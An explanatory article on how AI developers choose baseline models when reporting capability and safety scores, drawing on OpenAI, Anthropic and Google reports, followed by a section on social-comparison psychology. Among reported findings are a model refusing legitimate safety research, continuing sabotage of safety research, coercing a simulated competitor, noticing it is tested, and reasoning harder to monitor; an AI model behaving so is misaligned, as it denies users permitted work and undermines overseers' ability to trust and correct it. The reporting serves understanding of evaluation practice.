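# How AI developers choose comparison models in their capability and safety reports

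## What a comparison model is and what it tells a reader

A comparison model, sometimes called a baseline model, is an AI model whose score a developer prints beside a new model's score to help readers interpret it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish test results when they release a large language model (a system that produces text, computer code and other output in response to written instructions). In *The novelty exposed*, a review of 40 technical reports, Türkoğlu (2026) observes that developers usually compare a new model with other models. The developer chooses those models, and that choice determines much of what readers take the result to mean.

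Most of the results come from benchmarks. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, define a benchmark as a dataset of inputs and desired outputs for a specific task, plus a method of assessing performance. One question in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, is how far a boy runs in a week if he runs three 60-yard sprints three times a week. The desired output is 540 yards. A model's score is the share of such questions it gets right. Safety benchmarks work in much the same way, except that the desired output is often a refusal. On its Transparency Hub web page, Anthropic (2026) describes a test in which its model Claude Haiku 5.5 received 61 requests that break the company's rules, such as requests to write malware, ten times each. The score is the percentage that the model refused.

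Developers publish these scores in several places. The fullest is the system card (some developers call it a model card), which reports a model's capability and safety tests at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 runs to about 145 pages and covers many topics, including weapons-related knowledge, hacking, harmful requests, honesty and ordinary office work. A launch announcement, the post that presents the model to customers and the press, is far shorter and usually includes a handful of scores. Here, "release report" means any such document that a developer publishes with a new model, including technical reports.

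### Why a bare score means little

Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of the questions on a test of laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), uses this figure to explain that readers can't judge real-world risk from a raw score. The same model would score lower on harder questions, and its score also depends on whether it had to write its own answers or pick from a list.

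An absolute score can mean almost nothing, even to the people who measured it. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had another AI model rate them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattering the user or claiming to have finished an unfinished task. The rating model scored every behaviour in every session, including sessions that gave little opportunity for it, so the average depends heavily on the mix of sessions. Anthropic therefore says the scores are most useful for comparing models.

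The label on a score can also be vague. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics benchmarks. The figure is the accuracy that one outside organization published for one subset of one version of the benchmark. Another score labeled "MATH" might describe something else.

A comparison model partly solves this problem. If two models take the same test in the same way, question difficulty affects both scores, and the reader can look at the margin, which is the new model's score minus the comparison model's. A positive margin favours the new model on tests where a high score is good, but a negative margin favours it on tests that count harmful answers.

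### The kinds of comparison model

What a reader can learn from the margin depends on the comparison model. If it is a predecessor, meaning an earlier model from the same developer, the margin shows how much the newer model has changed. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful coding requests described above and its predecessor Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6%, a margin of 17.7 percentage points. This is useful to someone who already uses the older model and is thinking of upgrading, but it doesn't show what caused the change. Developers typically change the training data, the amount of training and the design of the model all at once, and Türkoğlu points out that comparing two finished systems then reveals little about the effect of any one of those changes.

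Comparing a model with its predecessor also doesn't show whether it leads, because a developer can improve on its own last model every year and still be behind every other developer. A claim of leadership requires a comparison with the strongest rival, meaning the model from another developer that does best on the test in question. Beating weaker rivals isn't enough. The strongest rival may differ from test to test, since the model that writes the best code may not be the one that refuses the most malware requests.

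Many buyers cannot afford the best model or do not need it. They want to know which model to buy at a given price, or which will run on the computers they own, so the sensible comparison for them is with a model of similar price or size. A small model that scores ten points below the best model in the world may still be the best small model. However, a table limited to one price class may show a clear winner without showing how far the whole class trails the best models.

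The fourth kind of comparison model is the same model without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and may add filters around them, and comparing against a version with these removed shows what the safeguards do. Anthropic calls its own the "helpful-only" version. The score without safeguards is also useful by itself. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing this way because the result approximates what a malicious user could get after finding a way past the safeguards. This comparison is the closest in a release report to a controlled experiment, since in principle only the safeguards differ. In practice, removing them may require further training, which can damage the model. In OpenAI's system card for o1, a model from 2024, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without them on two chemical and biological tests.

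Finally, a developer may compare a new model with an older one it has already judged safe, to decide whether the new one is also acceptable. In this case, the developer hopes the new model will be weaker. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 stays below its higher risk thresholds partly because Claude Opus 5.5, which is more capable on most of the company's tests, had stayed below them. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Sonnet scored 167.93 and Opus scored 169.12. A safety team can cite these scores as reassurance, and a salesperson can cite them to argue that Sonnet is nearly as good as Opus.

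### One score, four readings

Suppose a developer sends its new model a large set of harmful requests, and the model complies with 12% of them. The main comparisons for that rate are the predecessor's 20%, the best rival's 6%, the new model's 45% without safeguards, and the 10% limit in the developer's own rules.

| What stands beside the 12% | Its figure | New model's figure minus this one | How the 12% reads |
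|---|---|---|---|
| The predecessor | 20% | −8 points | Progress |
| The best rival | 6% | +6 points | A lag |
| The same model without safeguards | 45% | −33 points | Effective protection |
| The developer's limit | 10% | +2 points | A failure |

All four readings are correct. The model's compliance rate is two fifths lower than its predecessor's and twice the rival's. The safeguards stop nearly three quarters of the harmful requests that the unguarded version would carry out (33 of every 45), but the model still exceeds the limit its developer set. If the developer accepted the predecessor at 20%, it can also argue that a model at 12% must be acceptable.

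A launch announcement that gave only the 20% and the 45% would present the new model as a success, while the rival's marketing department could just as accurately say that the model lags behind. A developer that prints only the 20% isn't necessarily trying to deceive anyone. It may have picked the predecessor because most of its customers are deciding whether to upgrade, and it may have tested both models the same way. But readers would still be misled if the sentence above the table called the new model the safest on the market. Why a developer chose a comparison, whether it ran the comparison fairly, and whether the result misleads readers are separate questions.

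### Models, tests and conditions

Any table of results depends on three choices, which Stoltz and colleagues distinguish in their list of pitfalls in claims that one model beats another. Researchers typically pick the comparison models, usually re-score those models themselves, and can pick which benchmarks to report. Critics of a release report often call all three "cherry-picking", though each has its own effects and remedies.

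In the invented example, the choice of models determines whether the report prints the 20% or the 6%. The choice of tests determines what other results appear. A model that refused every request would comply with 0% of the harmful ones and be useless, so the compliance figure needs to appear with another measure, such as the share of harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses. Anthropic pairs its 61 forbidden coding requests with 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Haiku 5.5 helped with 98.9% of the permitted requests, up from 88.7% for its predecessor, so its higher refusal rate on forbidden requests did not come from refusing everything. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more legitimate ones. If Anthropic had shown only the results for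 malicious requests, with the same comparison model, readers would have seen only the improvement.

The choice of conditions covers whether to keep the filters that surround the commercial product, which instructions to give the models, and which harness to use (the software, prompts, tools and limits that connect a model to a test). Unequal conditions can make two equally good models score differently, but they can be hard to avoid. For example, Anthropic charts its models beside several from other developers on a benchmark of prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Three of the other developers' models, Qwen 3.8, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, were not tested on the tasks in which a model operates a computer through its screen, and Haiku 5.5 was easiest to attack on those tasks. Anthropic discloses this difference next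 to the chart, but a reader who skipped the note would assume that all the bars cover the same tasks.

The model without safeguards is hard to classify because it could be seen as a different model or as the same model tested under a second condition. It counts as a comparison model here because developers publish its score for the same reason as the others, to help readers interpret the score of the model they are releasing.

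### Human baselines and fixed thresholds

Release reports contain two other kinds of reference point. One is a human baseline, the score that people achieve on the same test. For tests of chemical and biological knowledge, McCaslin and colleagues expect expert performance to be the most informative reference in many cases, partly because it is more stable than the best score of recent models, which can change within months. A human baseline can also show whether an AI system matches specialists, which a comparison model cannot. For example, Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 includes a task in modelling and designing RNA sequences for which the company had results from 57 people from the top of the American labour market for machine learning in biology.

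The quality of human baselines varies a great deal, however. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 of them and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support robust comparisons between people and models, including the frequent claims of "super-human" performance. A baseline depends on who the participants were, how long they had and whether they were paid to try hard. Tired or unqualified participants produce a low baseline, which makes a model look stronger by comparison.

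A fixed threshold, such as the 10% limit in the example, is a level that the developer sets in advance and does not change when new models appear. A threshold can come from a human baseline. In a made-up case from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a laboratory test, so a lower score counts as strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level skill. Other thresholds describe an ability rather than a number. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the company has to judge from several tests whether a model has it.

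These reference points can partly replace one another. Where a human baseline would be too costly or unlawful to obtain, McCaslin and colleagues allow the developer of a less advanced model to show instead that the model scores below a leading one. Readers then learn how the two models compare, but they need another source to learn whether the leading model is itself dangerous.

### When a comparison is informative

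Developers cannot report every possible comparison, and a longer table is not necessarily a better one. A workable criterion is that an informative comparison answers the question that the report's claim raises. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its January 2026 notice of draft guidance. The practices start with defining an evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks, and only later cover running tests and reporting results. Türkoğlu makes a similar distinction between two readers. A user deciding whether to adopt a model needs a comparison between complete models, while a researcher deciding which idea to build on needs a test with and without that idea.

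To show that a model is "safer than our last model", a developer needs to compare it with its predecessor, and rivals' scores are irrelevant. "The safest model available" requires a comparison with the strongest rivals on that test, and "our safeguards work" requires one with the version without them. "Within our limit" requires only the limit, with no other model. Some claims need more than one comparison. Anthropic presents Claude Sonnet 5 as offering "near-Opus intelligence at Sonnet pricing", Opus being its more capable class of models. The relevant evidence is the Opus models' scores and the prices, not the many gains over Sonnet 4.6 that the system card documents. Anthropic states in the same document that Sonnet 5 trails its Opus and Mythos models in almost all cases, so readers can use the results to judge how close it comes to Opus.

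## Which models developers compare with in their published reports

In recent release reports, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compare a new model's capabilities with those of a predecessor and a few rival models, mostly one another's. They compare its safety mostly with that of their own earlier models, and they rarely explain either choice.

### OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra

A detailed recent example is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the flagship model it released in September 2026. Its nine tables contain 40 rows of scores, and each table has columns for the same five comparison models. These are Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5; and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. There are no columns for Meta's models, xAI's Grok models or any open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download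 and run.

OpenAI compared its model with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was stronger than Google's most recent larger model at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini 3.8 Flash scores about 41 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores 30 on the general capability index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google released no model above its Flash class for more than seven months, until Gemini 4 Argon on September 30.

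The columns are far from full, however. This is the number of scores that OpenAI printed for each comparison model:

| Subject of the table | Rows | Sol | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Professional work | 7 | 7 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Coding | 6 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Academic | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Science and health | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
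| Cybersecurity | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Alignment | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Long context | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstract reasoning | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **All** | **40** | **38** | **17** | **23** | **23** | **8** |

OpenAI filled 38 of Sol's 40 cells but only 71 of the rivals' 160, and it left every rival cell blank in 13 rows. It filled 21 of the 24 rival cells in the coding table but only 3 of 24 in the alignment table, which covers whether a model stays within what its users and developer intend.

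A cell may be blank because OpenAI didn't run the test on that model, the rival didn't publish a score, or OpenAI had a score and left it out. Readers mostly cannot tell which, since OpenAI gives a reason for blank cells in only one note. It says there that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 refuse most of the questions in three biology and chemistry tests, which explains six of the 89 blank rival cells. The note doesn't mention Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, whose cells are blank in the same three rows.

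According to other notes, the scores OpenAI printed come from different sources, which may be one reason the columns have so many gaps. OpenAI tested the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, and used Opus 5's answers wherever Fable 5.1 refused. For OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, it used results obtained by the benchmark's creators. Its Claude scores on BenchCAD, a design test, reflect changes to the test that Anthropic described in its Fable 5.1 system card. On two tests, the scores in the Fable columns are for Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards.

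### How the margin changes with the comparison model

Astra beats Sol in all 38 rows where Sol has a score. It beats the best rival shown in 21 of the 27 rows that include a rival, ties in one and trails in five. The size of its lead also depends on the comparison model, as these six rows illustrate:

| Test | Astra | Margin over Sol | Margin over the best rival shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work through a computer's command line) | 57.9% | +20.6 | +2.1 (Fable 5.1) |
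| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 64.6% | +42.2 | +12.0 (Fable 5.1) |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 41.4% | +23.3 | +10.0 (Fable 5.1) |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | +0.3 | −4.5 (Fable 5.1) |
| Internal design tasks | 50.0% | +2.6 | +14.2 (Fable 5) |
| SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 88.0% | +32.1 | +75.5 (Opus 5) |

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra scored far higher than Sol but about the same as Fable 5.1, so its lead looks large or small depending on which model it is compared with. Astra usually looks better when compared with Sol, its predecessor. In 22 of the 26 rows that include both Sol and a rival, the best rival had already beaten Sol, so Astra's margin over Sol is larger. This is partly because the best of up to four rivals is a harder standard than any single model. The last two rows of the table are exceptions.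 On SRE-Bench, Sol was much stronger than Opus 5, the only rival with a score, and OpenAI cites Sol in the text.

OpenAI's text relies on Sol for comparison much more than its tables do. For example, the text compares Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 with Sol's 65.7%, a lead of almost seven points. Opus 5 scored 70.2%, 2.4 points behind Astra, but that score appears only in the table near the end.

OpenAI also publishes unfavourable comparisons, including five rows in which Astra trails a rival. The largest gap is on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields. With tools, Astra scores 57.2%, behind Fable 5.1 (65.0%), Fable 5 (63.8%) and Opus 5 (63.6%). Sol's cell is blank in this row and one other, and OpenAI does not say why. Astra trails by less than half a point in two coding rows. The other two losses are on Artificial Analysis' coding and general indexes.

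Three Claude models score higher than Astra on the general index, which fits poorly with OpenAI's description of Astra as the world's most intelligent model. But the index is only one measure, and its owner revises it. On version 5.0, which Google DeepMind cites on its page for the later Gemini 4 models, Astra scores 57 and Fable 5.1 scores 49, which reverses their order. OpenAI did publish some results where Astra loses, but these don't show which tests it left out altogether.

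### Rivals in OpenAI's safety results

Only one of the six alignment rows includes any rival's score. It reports an internal test in which a model operates a computer and has chances to do something its user did not want. Astra caused an unwanted outcome in 2.4% of cases, compared with 9.5% for Fable 5.1, 11.5% for Opus 5, 18.3% for Fable 5 and 22.0% for Sol. To test the Claude models, OpenAI used a generic harness that works with both companies' models and switched off extra protections it normally uses with its own. OpenAI warns that Anthropic's safeguards and computer tools still differ from its own.

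This row shows that OpenAI can test rivals' behaviour. Some of the other alignment rows would be harder to extend to rivals' models. Two appear to involve Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding product Codex in which a second model can block risky commands, and rivals' models do not normally work inside Codex. Two more use hacking tasks, which rivals' models might refuse. It is less clear why the hallucinations row, which measures a model's misleading claims about its own abilities, could not include a Claude model.

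OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the company's own GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models on harmful requests, attempts to get round a model's refusals, factual errors and alignment. It also compares Astra with an OpenAI model, Sol, in a test by an outside company, Gray Swan, which ran 1,810 prompt-injection attacks. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% against Sol. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the system card, reports that Sol was much worse than Anthropic's Opus and Fable models in this area. Some of Astra's gain may therefore be catching up rather than a sign of unusually strong resistance to attacks.

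OpenAI explains part of its approach. It warns readers not to compare the new results with figures from older system cards, because its policies, grading methods and test questions change over time. That is a good reason to retest old models and publish their new scores, but it doesn't justify leaving out rivals' models, which OpenAI could test under the same conditions.

Comparing a new model with rivals' models would also help with a weakness in comparing it with its predecessors. OpenAI built many of its safety tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it used automated attackers to write prompts specifically to defeat its GPT models. OpenAI notes that low scores for GPT-5.5 and Sol on those prompts are therefore expected. A new model can improve on such scores partly because nobody chose the questions to target its weaknesses. Nobody chose them to target a rival's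 model either, so the rival's score would show how well a model does without that disadvantage.

The size of a reported improvement can depend even on which of its own models a developer compares with. In a test of realistic office tasks, run without the instruction to ask for the user's approval, Astra produced unwanted outcomes in 3.4% of cases, compared with 18.8% for Sol and 13.5% for GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in Sol's family. Astra's rate is 15.4 percentage points lower than Sol's and 10.1 points lower than Terra's. OpenAI reports the rates for both, along with 19.7% for a third model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

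Comparing a model with its predecessor can also show that the new model is worse in some respects. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor for signs of misbehaviour than Sol's, and lists this among the most important facts about the launch. OpenAI reported in the earlier system card for GPT-5.6 that those models went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5 did.

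### Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a similar split. According to the news article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the main comparison models for capability are the predecessor Claude Opus 4.6 and two rivals, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counted 18 comparisons with rivals in the card and found that Mythos Preview beat the best rival in 17, by a median of 13.1 points. The scores all come from Anthropic, and R&D World notes that nobody had independently verified them.

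Anthropic tests alignment mainly with an automated audit. One AI model acts as an investigator, inventing users, documents and tools to try to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test. Another copy of the investigating model then scores the conversations. Anthropic ran about 2,300 of these investigations on each model. It compared Mythos Preview only with earlier Claude models, saying it had designed the audit specifically for Claude models.

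Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with xAI's Grok 4.20 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, as well as models from OpenAI and Google. It used Petri 2.0, a smaller audit tool that it has released publicly. Petri has a public set of starting scenarios and simulates all the users and tools, so models from different companies can take the same test. Anthropic ran 362 investigations per model and reported six measures: misaligned behaviour, cooperation with misuse, deception of the user, flattery, encouragement of a user's delusions, and how often the model remarked that it might be in a test.

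The choice of judges is a strength of this comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 acted as investigators, and three models from different companies (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) scored each transcript. Anthropic averaged the three scores, which would dilute the effect if one judge favoured its own developer's models. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, because in a separate test some of its older models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, scored transcripts more leniently when they believed a Claude model had written them.

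Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview consistently ranked at or near the top on the safety measures, but that Claude models remarked more often than other developers' models that they were being tested. The second result is unfavourable and weakens the first, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The comparison used a significantly earlier version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says was generally weaker on these measures than the final one. It may therefore understate how well the final model does, but readers have to rely on Anthropic's internal tests as evidence of that.

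Anthropic also compares Mythos Preview only with Claude models on two honesty and accuracy tests that other developers' models could take. One is SimpleQA Verified, Google's benchmark of factual accuracy, and the other is MASK, a public benchmark of whether a model will, under pressure, state something it believes to be false. The explanation that the audit suits only Claude does not apply to these tests. Their results can show progress from one Claude model to the next, but not that Mythos Preview is the most honest model available.

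Some of the comparisons with predecessors are unflattering, as in OpenAI's system cards. Mythos Preview refused to help with legitimate AI safety research in 18% of test requests, up from 12% for Opus 4.6. Outside testers also started models partway through tasks in which they had apparently already begun to sabotage safety research. An early version of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. In a simulated vending-machine business run by the testing company Andon Labs, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was substantially more aggressive than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. For example, it made one competitor dependent on it for supplies, then threatened to cut off those supplies to control the competitor's prices.

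### Google's Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, has a capability table that compares the new model with its predecessor, Gemini 3.6 Flash, and three rivals: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The table leaves out Anthropic's and OpenAI's most capable models. Google doesn't explain this selection, but the first two rows list prices, which suggests that the company had cost-conscious buyers in mind. Gemini 3.7 Flash costs $0.75 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) at an introductory rate, while the rivals cost between $1.25 and $2.00.

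The table has 20 rows of test scores. The predecessor has a score in all of them, Sonnet 5 and Terra in 19 each, and Muse Spark in six. Google's model trails at least one rival in ten rows and scores slightly below its predecessor in two rows on reading scientific charts. A developer that wanted only to look good would not have published this table, but Google can still benefit from it. A model that wins half its comparisons at less than half the price of two of its three rivals may still attract buyers.

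In the safety section, Google compares Gemini 3.7 Flash with its own Gemini 3.6 Flash, not with competitors' models. It reports only the differences between the two on five automated tests. For instance, violations of its safety policies in text conversations rose by 1.17 percentage points, and unjustified refusals rose by 0.84. Google checked the losses by hand and concluded that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not serious. Because Google doesn't publish absolute rates, readers can't compare these results with another company's, even if both used similar questions. They also can't tell whether an increase of 1.17 points is a small change to a high rate or a doubling of a low one.

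For dangerous capabilities, Google mostly uses fixed thresholds, but it also compares Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro. It reports that 3.7 Flash is about as good as 3.1 Pro at acting without detection and better at recognizing its situation, including whether it is in a test. The card thus compares the model with one predecessor on routine safety and with an older one from a larger class on these more serious abilities.

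The rival models that Google compares with change from card to card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), published 23 days before the August card for 3.7 Flash, included GPT-5.6 Luna and xAI's Grok 4.5, but the August table includes neither. In February, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) compared that larger model with Gemini 3 Pro and with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, among others. Some of this turnover is inevitable, because rivals release new models and a Pro model competes with more expensive products than a Flash model does. But the changes mean readers can't track Google's models against one fixed rival across successive cards.

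Google compares its most capable models with the most capable rivals. Its page for Gemini 4 Carbon includes scores for the model's predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, and three rivals: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. Carbon loses some of these comparisons. On a version of OSWorld, for example, it scores 81.5% and Opus 5.5 scores 87.2%. The page has no column for xAI or for Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.3 was available for comparison. xAI's Grok 4.7 tied with Argon and Astra at 68% on CWE-bench, a test of repairing security flaws, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*. Carbon scored 71%, so leaving Grok out did not hide a defeat on that test.

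Developers occasionally state a rule for choosing comparison models. In its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* from August 2025, Google says that, for fairness, it compares only models without additional tool calls, meaning that they cannot use extra software such as a search engine during the test. The rule makes the comparison more equal, but it excludes any rival that its developer offers mainly with tools. Someone who wants to know which product gives the best answers would need to see those rivals too.

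### What makes rivals hard to include

Time is one practical constraint. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash with dates of July 21, August 13 and September 2, 2026. A developer that spent a month testing Gemini 3.6 Flash would have finished after Google had replaced it. The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash is dated one day before OpenAI released Astra, which may partly explain why its column has only eight scores. But OpenAI does not give this explanation, and it still filled five of the six coding cells.

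Timing even affects which version of a developer's own model is tested. Anthropic compared an early version of Mythos Preview with rival models, and Andon Labs also tested an early version. Anthropic says it regrets that it could not give Andon Labs the final model.

Developers may also lack access to a rival's model. Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, and Google limited Argon to selected users when it announced the model at the end of September. Other developers can still copy scores published by the rival or by an outside tester such as Artificial Analysis, which published results for Argon on the day of the announcement. But these scores cover only the tests that someone else chose to run, so a developer can't use them to see how a rival's model would do on the developer's own private safety test.

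Cost is a weaker explanation for the large companies. Artificial Analysis calculated that each task in its general index cost an average of $3.26 to run with Astra and $1.99 with Argon at a launch discount, or $3.98 at Argon's normal price. At Astra's rate, a test of 1,000 similar tasks would cost about $3,260. That could be a serious expense for a university group that wants to test ten models several times, but not for a company that can train a model like Astra. Staff time may be the greater burden. OpenAI had to set up a separate harness to test the Claude models on computer use. The tasks can also be slow. OpenAI estimates that each OSWorld 2.0 task takes Astra roughly 40 minutes and Sol 75.

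Refusals are more of a problem on the tests that matter most for safety. If a rival's model declines most biology questions, its score is a poor measure of its knowledge of the subject, and OpenAI's decision to leave such scores out is defensible. The rival's service may also pass the question to a different model. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a very broad range of biology questions causes Anthropic's service to switch from Fable 5 to the less capable Opus 4.8. A tester who didn't notice the switch would record Opus 4.8's answers under Fable 5's name. Only the developer can easily avoid these problems, by testing a version without safeguards. Outsiders usually don't have that version, so they have to publish a score that understates the model's ability, use the developer's score, or leave the score out.

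Some tests, however, measure refusals. A safety test that counts how often a model helps with harmful requests can include any publicly available model, and refusals count in the model's favour. Refusals can therefore explain blanks in the science and cybersecurity tables better than they can explain why OpenAI's and Google's tests of harmful requests don't include rivals' models.

The conditions developers attach to their models may also discourage testing. According to thezvi, Anthropic does not want rivals to use Fable 5 for advanced machine learning that could help them train leading models, and it has built in countermeasures. Customers must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, so a company with a secret set of test questions might hesitate to send them to a competitor. OpenAI still tested Fable 5 internally, and the Astra announcement gives Fable 5's scores on OpenAI's own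 design, data science, database and computer-use safety tasks.

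## How people choose whom to compare themselves with

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people choose whom to compare themselves with. They call that person the comparison target. An upward comparison is with someone who seems to be doing better, a downward comparison with someone who seems to be doing worse, and a lateral comparison with an apparent equal.

Whom people compare themselves with matters because they find it hard to judge themselves in isolation. As Morina (2021) explains in *Comparisons Inform Me Who I Am*, the same person might feel rich or poor, or healthy or sick, depending on the standard they use. A standard picked at random can shift a person's judgment, even when they readily dismiss it as irrelevant.

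### Festinger's search for accuracy

Leon Festinger, the American psychologist who founded this field of research, proposed in *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954) that people have a drive to find out whether their opinions are correct and what they can do. Mistakes about either can be punishing or even fatal, as when a weak swimmer sets out across a wide river.

People can sometimes test an ability directly, but they often need to know how others perform to interpret the result. A runner can time herself over ten kilometres, but she can't tell whether 50 minutes is good without knowing other runners' times. A poet depends even more on others, because he has no similar measure of how well he writes and has to rely largely on readers' opinions.

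People who want accurate knowledge of themselves should prefer targets who are similar to them. A runner already knows that she is slower than an Olympic champion and faster than a young child, so she learns little from comparing herself with either. She learns more from a clubmate of the same age who trains as often as she does. People can be similar in their scores or in their circumstances, such as age and training, and the most informative target may depend on which kind of similarity is meant. Morina describes the preferred target in Festinger's theory as similar but somewhat better.

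Hundreds of studies followed. Even so, *Social Comparison Activity Under Threat* (1989) repeats an old joke that the theory was social psychology's "second favorite".

### The rank-order experiment

Wheeler (1966), in *Motivation as a determinant of upward comparison*, devised what became the standard method for testing whom people choose to compare themselves with. He gave men a personality test and told each of them that he ranked fourth in a group of seven. Each man could then pick any one of the other ranks and see that person's score.

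Most of the men chose someone next to them in the ranking, and most chose someone above them. Wheeler told some participants that the test would decide who could attend a desirable seminar, and others that it would decide who had to attend an undesirable one. Men who were told about the desirable seminar were more likely to choose someone near the top.

An upward choice in this experiment may be an attempt to feel good, rather than modesty or a search for bad news. The man in fourth place already knows that the man in third place did better, but not by how much. If his own score is 70 and he discovers that third place scored 71, he can conclude that he is practically as good. Wheeler found that the men who chose high-ranking targets also tended to assume that they resembled people of high rank, and he concluded that they expected the comparison to confirm this.

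A later version separated this hope from the need for information. Wheeler, Shaver and colleagues (1969), in *Factors determining choice of a comparison other*, tested people in groups of nine and told each person that they ranked fifth. Some believed the test measured intellectual flexibility, a desirable trait, and others believed it measured intellectual rigidity, an undesirable one. Some knew the approximate range of scores in the group, and others knew only their own score.

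Participants who didn't know the range tended to ask first for the highest score, as the researchers had predicted. This is a sensible way to interpret the scores, since 60 is impressive if the highest is 62 and mediocre if it is 100. Participants who knew the range asked for a more desirable score than their own, which meant a higher one if the trait was flexibility and a lower one if it was rigidity. Among those scores, they most often chose the one closest to their own. Wheeler and colleagues concluded that people first find the ends of the scale, then try to confirm that they resemble those who are better off, and then that they differ from those who are worse off.

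When the researchers instead asked participants to pick someone to interact with later in the hour, the strongest tendency was now to choose the two people with the most desirable scores in the group. Wheeler and colleagues attribute this to participants having to meet the other person publicly. People may not want to be seen with someone who is useful to compare themselves with privately.

### Downward comparison under threat

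In 1981, the psychologist Thomas Wills proposed that people who feel threatened compare themselves with others who are worse off to raise their self-esteem. For example, a student who fails an exam might look for a classmate with a lower mark. She would learn little about how to pass next time, but she might feel better.

Wills's theory was influential, but researchers have had trouble confirming it. *Comparison-Level Preferences After Performance* notes that several studies failed to find that threat makes people want to compare downward, which led some investigators to question the theory's basic principles. *Downward social comparison in the minimal intergroup situation* reports a test using groups that the experimenters created. The researchers predicted that people who had expected to succeed because of their own qualities and then failed would feel most threatened, and so would compare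 downward the most. The results did not support this prediction.

The evidence may be mixed because "comparing" covers several activities. *Social Comparison Activity Under Threat* argues that some threatened people judge themselves against those who are worse off but seek information and contact from those who are better off. Judging oneself against a less fortunate person can protect self-esteem, while meeting a more fortunate person can offer motivation, hope and help with improving one's situation. Someone with a serious illness might think "at least I'm not as sick as he is" and still prefer to talk to a patient who has recovered. An experiment would classify her as comparing upward if it recorded only whose company she sought, but downward if it recorded only how she rated her own health.

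### Four motives for comparing

Psychologists now usually distinguish four motives, following a 1997 review by Constantine Sedikides and Michael Strube. Schlechter, Meyer and Morina (2023), in *Comparison Is the Thief of Joy?*, describe what each one involves:

| Motive | What the person wants | Target it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (accuracy-seeking) | The truth about themselves | Whoever best shows where they stand |
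| Self-enhancement | A positive view of themselves | Usually someone worse off |
| Self-improvement | To get better at something | Someone better off whose level seems attainable |
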